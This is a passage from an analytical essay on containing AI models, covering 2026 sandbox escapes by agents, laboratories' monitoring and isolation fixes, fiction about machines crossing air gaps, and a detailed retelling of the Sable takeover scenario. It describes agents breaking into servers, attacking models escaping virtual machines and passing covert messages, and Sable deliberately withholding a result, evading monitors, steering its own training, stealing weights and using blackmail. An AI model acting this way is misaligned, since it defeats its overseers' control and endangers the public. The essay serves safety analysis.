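These systems all ran in sandboxes on connected machines, not behind air gaps. The incidents are good evidence that such isolation fails, because a model breaks it or because nobody has switched it on. They provide very little evidence about how well a physical gap would hold.

No report of these incidents describes a model persuading an operator to open a connection, and nobody appears to have documented such a case anywhere. The closest example is from the attack on Hugging Face, when an agent proposed sending "ONE polite email" to the owner of a data set to ask for access. The agent raised an ethical concern about social engineering and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One replied that nobody should send the email without explicit consent. This exchange is mildly encouraging, although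 the same group of agents was breaking into other people's servers at the time.

The lack of cases in which a model persuaded an operator to connect it is weak evidence that operators can resist persuasion, because these models had no need to persuade anyone. If companies close the links that models used in 2026, more of the remaining routes will depend on people, and a capable system trying to get connected would have more reason to persuade them.

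Successful persuasion might also be hard to recognise. If an oracle occasionally mentioned that a network cable would make updates easier, and a technician eventually plugged one in, the log would record an ordinary decision by the technician, who might sincerely call it their own idea.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by improving isolation, increasing monitoring and training their models to be less reckless. Isolation and monitoring affect the connections directly.

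Before the July incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on a single defence, the settings of the test environment, and nobody had checked them carefully enough. Afterwards, it paused its cybersecurity tests and built a program that monitors for a model probing its surroundings or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to run such tests without internet access by default and to confirm before each test that the model is offline.

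Testers must also confirm that each task can be solved, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. They should write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions rather than "You do not have internet access", which is false if someone has left a connection open. A model can still follow the first wording in that case.

Starting in April, Anthropic had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But this work overlooked the tests that other companies ran, which had the open connection. McGurk found a similar problem in assessments of industry, where a company could secure its main network connection well and forget a contractor's line.

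OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that its most capable models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise on a large stored collection of web pages. The company also had its strongest models attack its defences and gave them the source code. According to 程, the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), worth tens of millions of yuan.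 The attacking models escaped from the virtual machines meant to hold them. They also got limited internet access through nearly every service that had to stay connected, including those for monitoring and checking identities.

The attacking models could even pass messages between tasks that shared only hardware. In most of these experiments, researchers had told the models which channel to use or how to encode the messages, so the results measure what the models can do with help. They are still a good reason to think that cutting off internet access is not enough to contain a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

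By November, monitoring would automatically stop a training job if it detected that the model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move about 4.4 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights of a large model but plenty for a small program or a list of passwords. Automatic detection is probably the bigger improvement, because in July agents were online for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to discover them.

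### Proposals for air-gapped development

After the July attack, some security specialists argued that companies should test their most capable models behind real air gaps. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture said, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said that companies should definitely consider air gaps. Both work for firms that sell security, but the incidents support their advice. Without a physical connection to the internet, the ExploitGym agents could not have reached Hugging Face, and an accidental setting could not have put Claude online.

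The best-known plan for isolating whole models is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which predates the incidents. The report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states when they make theft a top priority. It lists completely isolated networks for training, research and other work with the weights among the measures that companies would still have to develop to reach that level. RAND expected such efforts to take perhaps five years. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out more detailed requirements for the highest level.

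RAND's security levels are meant to keep thieves out, so a company could reach the highest one without checking whether the model's own outputs were safe to carry across the air gap. The company would need to add that check, and most of the precautions about operators, before it could rely on an isolated network to contain the model.

程 reports that OpenAI admits complete physical isolation is not currently feasible, because the company needs outside services to run its training and monitor its experiments. The obstacle is convenience and cost more than physics. The training text is easy to carry in. Fifteen trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives. But a company would also have to bring the software, the repair staff and the people who monitor the experiments inside the isolated site, and carry in every update by hand.

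Nobody appears to have published the full cost of training a leading model on air-gapped machines. Microsoft spent 18 months putting a finished model on an air-gapped cloud, which gives some idea of the delay, though training would be a much larger job. Few companies are likely to accept such a delay unless their rivals must accept it too. It is cheaper to start with testing, which needs fewer machines and takes less time.

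Monitoring is particularly awkward. Industrial sites often use a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, so that managers can see readings from a plant without being able to send anything back. A dangerous AI could use those readings to send information out. A diode that only let data in would prevent this, but then nobody outside could see what the model was doing. The people monitoring it would have to work on the site, which would give the system more operators to influence.

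Even a perfect air gap around training would usually be temporary, because the company builds the model to sell it and most customers want to use it over the internet. After testing, staff will move the weights off the isolated system and connect the model on purpose.

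## How science fiction and safety analysis differ

In each of these seven stories, a machine gets past whatever was isolating it.

| Story | What isolates the machine | Who opens the connection | Why | What the machine then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966, filmed 1970) | A sealed mountain with its own power supply | The American and Soviet leaders | To learn what the other side's machine can do | Joins the Soviet machine and rules by threatening to fire missiles |
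| *Demon Seed* (1977) | Its designer's refusal to give it a terminal | The designer, who left a terminal connected at home | He liked to work at home | Takes over his house and forces his wife to bear a child |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Limits wired into it, and a police force | A hired hacker and a daughter of the family that owns it | Money, an antidote and a wish for change | Merges with the family's other AI |
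| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | A dead planet, far from every network | Researchers who follow its recipes | To get rich | Kills those who have not fled, and escapes |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Separation from the defence networks | A general, under orders | To stop a virus | Starts a nuclear war |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A locked apartment | A visiting programmer | Sympathy and love | Kills its maker and leaves the programmer locked in |
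| Prometheus, in *Life 3.0* (2017) | No internet connection, and strict rules for staff | A widowed operator on the night shift | Grief | Escapes |

Isolation fails in all seven stories, but we can't infer from them how often it would fail in reality. A story in which isolation held would have little plot, and nobody can count the stories that went unwritten for that reason. Incident reports have a similar bias, since companies write about escapes and not about periods without them. But when Anthropic searched its test runs, it also counted those without escapes, so readers can calculate a rate.

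In five of the seven stories, people open the connection because they want something practical, such as information, money, a working defence network or an evening's work at home. Only Caleb in *Ex Machina* and Steve in *Life 3.0* act out of love or grief. In three of the stories, nobody decided to release anything. The designer in *Demon Seed* forgot about his terminal, Vinge's researchers thought they were building a better computer, and Steve thought he was helping his wife to remember. These stories resemble the incidents of 2026 more than the popular image of a machine persuading someone to release it would suggest.

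### One gatekeeper or a whole institution

In most of the stories, one person still makes the decision in a single moment. Even in *Terminator 3*, where a whole government is involved, the audience watches a single general give a command. A film needs a character to follow, and a committee approving a network change over several weeks would be hard to make exciting.

Safety researchers propose dividing the decision to release an AI among several people, but in their own examples they have relied on a lone gatekeeper almost as much as film-makers have. The AI-box game has one gatekeeper, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about useful answers involves only one person, Alice.

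Institutions can fail without an AI persuading anyone. Anthropic's tests were online because two companies misunderstood each other about a setting, so training someone like Caleb to resist persuasion would not have helped. At OpenAI, staff let the tests continue after one alarm and restarted them after another. Each step probably looked reasonable to the people who took it.

None of these steps looked like a release, either. A laboratory can require two signatures before anyone plugs in a network cable, because everyone can recognise that act. It is much harder to write a rule for an act that nobody thinks of as opening a connection. Among the fictional characters, Vinge's researchers come closest to opening a connection without realising it, since each node they add differs only slightly from the one before.

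### What the machine wants, and whether it needs help

Ava wants to leave, and Wintermute wants to become something larger. Safety researchers usually argue that a system might seek an internet connection without any such desire, merely to finish its work, because a connection is useful for almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would converge on the same means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description well, since they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored.

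The difference affects how a laboratory should defend itself. A system that needs a connection for a task may leave the barrier alone if it can do the task offline, which is why Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution. This would not stop a system like Wintermute, which wants freedom itself. But a laboratory could repeatedly ask a system like the Hugging Face agents whether it wanted to be free, get an honest "no" every time, and learn nothing about what it would do when it was stuck.

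Fiction and the 2026 incidents also differ on whether the machine needs people. Ava needs someone to open her door, and Wintermute needs someone to speak the password. The agents in the 2026 incidents used connections that people had left in place, or broke through software, and needed no further help. Fiction may be the better guide to air gaps, because a system can ordinarily cross one only if someone carries something over it. If companies close the software routes, the remaining routes will depend more on people, as they do in *Neuromancer*.

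Machines in films tend to announce themselves. Colossus addresses the world, and Skynet starts a war. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?* that a smart AI would instead hide its plans until it had code running elsewhere, so its makers might not notice the escape. In 2026, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents were online, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. Neither case required much cunning from the models, so an escape can stay hidden simply because nobody is looking in the right place.

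### What fiction saw early, and what it leaves out

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom granted in their 2012 paper on oracles that fiction had dealt with AI safety before academics did. The dates in the table support this. Jones wrote about rival governments connecting their machines in 1966, seven years before Lampson described the confinement problem. *Demon Seed* featured a forgotten home terminal in 1977, long before most people could work from home. *Neuromancer* described an AI hiring people to do what it could not, almost forty years before GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle for it. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, one of the safety precautions comes from the thing it is supposed to contain. Any laboratory whose oracle helps design its safety procedures should consider that possibility.

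Fiction writers have been less interested in wrong settings, contractors and software dependencies (outside programs that a system relies on). All three have caused real failures, including the Slammer worm and the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. A story about agents escaping through a package repository would need a long explanation of what package repositories are.

The television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which began in 2003, is a good exception. In it, hostile machines disable a human fleet through back doors in a navigation program that nearly every ship uses. A scientist working for the military had let one of the machines' agents help him write the program. The old warship *Galactica* survives because its commander never let anyone network its computers. In *The Galactica option* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan uses the name for a policy of disconnecting things from the internet.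 He thinks this would suit many refrigerators and electricity substations now that AI hackers are online. He guesses that an air gap makes a system about a thousand times more secure, but accepts that someone can still carry in a USB stick.

*Galactica* is a rare story in which isolation works, but the gap only has to keep hostile machines out, not hold one in.

### The Sable scenario

Safety analysts also write stories, and one of the most detailed takes up three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story at length. AI in Context, which adapted the story for a 40-minute video about the book, reproduces more of the story's wording in a document listing its changes.

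A company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, an AI that remembers what it learns, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours, on 200,000 processors. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when the book came out. During the run Sable produces over a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all, so Sable is in much the same position as Vinge's prisoner. It escapes as follows:

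1. Sable gives roughly 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks.
2. After an hour, its way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer reliably recognise thoughts about escape.
3. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's results.
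4. This training strengthens whatever thinking seems to have produced the right answers. While it solves problems, Sable therefore keeps repeating the thoughts that it wants its later versions to have.
5. It proves several modest theorems but withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract too much attention.
6. The engineers are pleased with the results and carry out the training. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

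Sable changes the product Galvanic is about to sell, and Galvanic connects it to the internet in order to sell it, without any persuasion from Sable. Even a perfect air gap around the overnight run would have made no difference, because Galvanic carries the weights out itself.

On the customers' networks, copies of Sable start working together. They steal Sable's full weights, eight terabytes of data, perhaps by exploiting corporate spies or software flaws, or by hiding the data in ordinary file transfers. They get 2,000 processors through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting computing power from existing server farms, and run a central copy that nobody monitors. Sable then breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model meant for the public, with weights it designed.

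Sable recruits most of its human helpers only after it escapes. It befriends lonely people, runs social media accounts through human stand-ins, and earns wages as a remote freelancer, using generated video to pass interviews. It supplies criminals with software, influences lobbyists, has an intermediary keep robots in a remote barn, and tries to bribe biologists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander adds people who believe Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. Most of these helpers could be useful without knowing they were working for an escaped AI. None of them has to let the AI out, as Caleb does, so even perfect screening of a laboratory's operators would not have stopped them.

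Sable also fears rival AI systems, so it sabotages other companies' training runs. It cannot reach some military laboratories because they are behind air gaps. The air gaps therefore hold in this scenario by safety researchers, but they protect only the laboratories. Sable then releases a virus that gives people cancer, which leaves the survivors dependent on Sable-mini for cures and on robots for labour. It later becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

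### What a scenario can show

Someone writing a scenario, unlike someone making an argument, has to explain how an isolated system might influence the world through its training, and readers can then look for the step that fails. Someone listing every file, cable and spare part that crossed Galvanic's boundary could easily leave out the product itself, a mistake that is hard to make after reading the story.

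Jakub Kraus, a journalist who reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), points out that people could make Sable's task harder at each obstacle it gets past. Researchers could treat a new and unreadable style of thinking as a reason to stop. Companies could guard their weights better, and cheap language models could check an AI's outputs and emails for signs of malice. Limiting outgoing data would be especially simple. If Galvanic had let only ten gigabytes a day leave its network, stealing eight terabytes would have taken 800 days.

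A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. Suppose Sable must get past ten obstacles and has an 80 per cent chance at each. It gets past all ten only 11 per cent of the time. If it instead has three independent ways past each obstacle, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, it succeeds 92 per cent of the time. A story follows only one path past the obstacles. Readers may think the outcome is far-fetched because that path is, or they may forget that the obstacles could have stopped Sable.

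Yudkowsky and Soares rely on there being many paths to the same ending. According to SuperSummary, they present only the ending as a prediction, and compare Sable to the chess program Stockfish. A beginner cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can safely predict that it will win. The comparison is fair if an escaping AI has many independent options, but weaker if one defence blocks several at once. The limit on outgoing data, for example, would block every method of theft that uses the network. The comparison is also weaker because a laboratory designs its own network, while Stockfish's opponents cannot change the board before the game starts.

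AI in Context's video is a partial test of how much the story's details matter. In its version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one mind, and retrains itself directly. AI in Context made some of these changes to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design. The plot still works with these changes, which suggests that the more exotic details are not essential. However, AI in Context chose the new details to fit an existing plot, so this is much weaker evidence than if someone had started from current systems and independently reached the same ending.

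Critics have focused on the story's assumptions. Alexander calls it unnecessarily dramatic. He particularly dislikes the invented discovery that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more machines, because it seems designed to produce the sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and many others don't. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which an AI gradually becomes untrustworthy during internal testing, is released to the public for ordinary commercial reasons, and slowly gains control of the economy because that is profitable. He thinks the elaborate escapes are left over from about 2005, when sceptics insisted that nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI internet access, a claim to which he writes that the only reasonable reply now is "lol".

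The events of 2026 support Alexander on this point. Companies connected their models on purpose, and the models that got out did so through ordinary carelessness. But his objection is somewhat weaker for a laboratory that does keep its system behind an air gap, because elaborate escapes become relevant again as easier ones are ruled out. OpenAI has since stopped giving its most capable models internet access during training.

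Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book depends on AI going very quickly from less capable than people to far more capable, and that it hardly defends this assumption. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not need it, but the speed does make a large difference to containment. If capability grows over years, laboratories will see clumsy escapes before skilful ones and can repair their barriers in between, as they tried to do after July 2026. If it jumps overnight, they may have no chance to repair the barrier after its first serious test.

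Kraus finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI, even when intelligence agencies detect Sable's attacks and a plague lasts for years. His objection looks stronger now than when he made it in December 2025, because the attack on Hugging Face has given investigators, courts and newspapers reason to ask whether an AI was involved. But OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to their own agents in June and let the test continue, so people may correctly suspect an AI and still misjudge how serious the problem is.

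### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote one of the best-known criticisms of reasoning from stories, a 2007 essay called *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had already used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by mentioning *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

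Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories "don't use probability distributions". A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20, but a novelist has to choose one. If each of the last four columns in the table at the start of this section had eight equally likely entries, a story would be one of 4,096 possible combinations. Someone who asks "Will it be like *Ex Machina*?" has picked one of them without evidence that it deserves more attention than the others. He argues that finding the possibilities worth considering is most of the work, and that people who start from a film skip it.

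Yudkowsky also thinks that films do harm even when nobody believes them. Viewers did not hide in shelters on the date of *Terminator*'s nuclear war, but when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would bring up that war as if it had happened on another planet. He admits doing the same. He once defended a point about brain implants by saying that a character in one of Vinge's novels had lost most of his hardware, then realised that no such person existed.

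For a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their humanity, hope for ease but fear becoming obsolete, and hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear losing interest in one another. The fourth pair, which fits *Colossus*, is the hope that AI will give people power over others and the fear that it will turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue that these hopes and fears can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they have little to do with the real technology. The Royal Society's 2018 report on AI narratives also warned that exaggerated hopes and fears could mislead public debate, though it valued stories for getting people interested in AI.

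This research shows which fears writers return to, but it doesn't show which of those fears are realistic. It does explain why stories about revolt are much more common than stories about a wrong setting. A revolt is about power, which interested people long before computers existed.

Stories may also affect how AI systems behave. A novel about a machine's escape is poor evidence that escapes will happen, but it could make one slightly more likely if Anthropic's researchers are right that their models were copying science fiction when they blackmailed people in tests.

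Philosophers have defended fiction on other grounds. Catherine Elgin, for example, treats novels as extended thought experiments. Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones illustrates the idea. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, tying a light stone to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Galileo could refute the old theory without dropping any stones, because the theory contradicted itself and readers could see that for themselves.

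Few stories work as cleanly as Galileo's argument. He had no say in what followed from the theory, but Garland decided whether Caleb would open the door, so *Ex Machina* can't show that people in Caleb's place would do what he did. It can show that a decent and intelligent person might have reasons to open the door, which is enough to answer someone who says that only a fool or a traitor would release a dangerous machine. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, made a related distinction in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a reply to Yudkowsky. A novel may give a reader an idea worth investigating even though its events aren't evidence.

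Sympathy for a machine seems not to depend on its having a body. James, the technology worker who tried to rescue ChatGPT, acted much like Caleb after exchanging only text with it, without the face and locked room that seem essential to Ava's story in the film. No comparable evidence supports the film's ending, in which the rescued machine leaves its rescuer to die.

### Holding safety scenarios to the same test

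Sable is fiction by the standard of Yudkowsky's essay, because it follows one path, has vivid detail, and was shaped partly to suit its readers. The If Anyone Builds It website says its authors chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says they made events unusually slow and easy to follow, because a faster version would have felt less plausible even if it was just as likely. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says they didn't want readers to attribute Sable's success to a cynical view of AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be worse than Galvanic.

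These are sensible choices for a storyteller, and Yudkowsky and Soares are open about them. But when an author adjusts events until they feel plausible, that plausibility is not evidence that they would happen. The arguments in the rest of the book have to support the ending, and readers who reject those arguments should not change their minds because of the Sable story. If Yudkowsky was right in 2007 that people find it hard to undo the effect of a vivid story by concentrating, labelling the details as invented helps only a little.

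The same test applies to shorter scenarios. Vinge's prisoner does fairly well, because almost nothing depends on the house or the exact speed of thought. Tegmark's version with Steve does worse as a forecast, since it depends on a bereaved man, a night shift and an old laptop, but Tegmark guards against that reading by describing other ways the AI could escape. *AI 2027* is less dramatic than Sable, which makes it easier to believe but not necessarily more likely, and it can mislead readers who mistake the lack of drama for realism.

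Unlike novelists, analysts could publish a dozen scenarios instead of one, give a rough probability for each important step, and say in advance what observations would count against each scenario. For instance, a scenario that depended on nobody suspecting an AI would have lost credibility in July 2026. Analysts could also write scenarios in which the air gap holds for ten years, and explain what the staff did each week to maintain it. Such a story would bore most readers, but a laboratory could compare it with its own routine and see what was missing.
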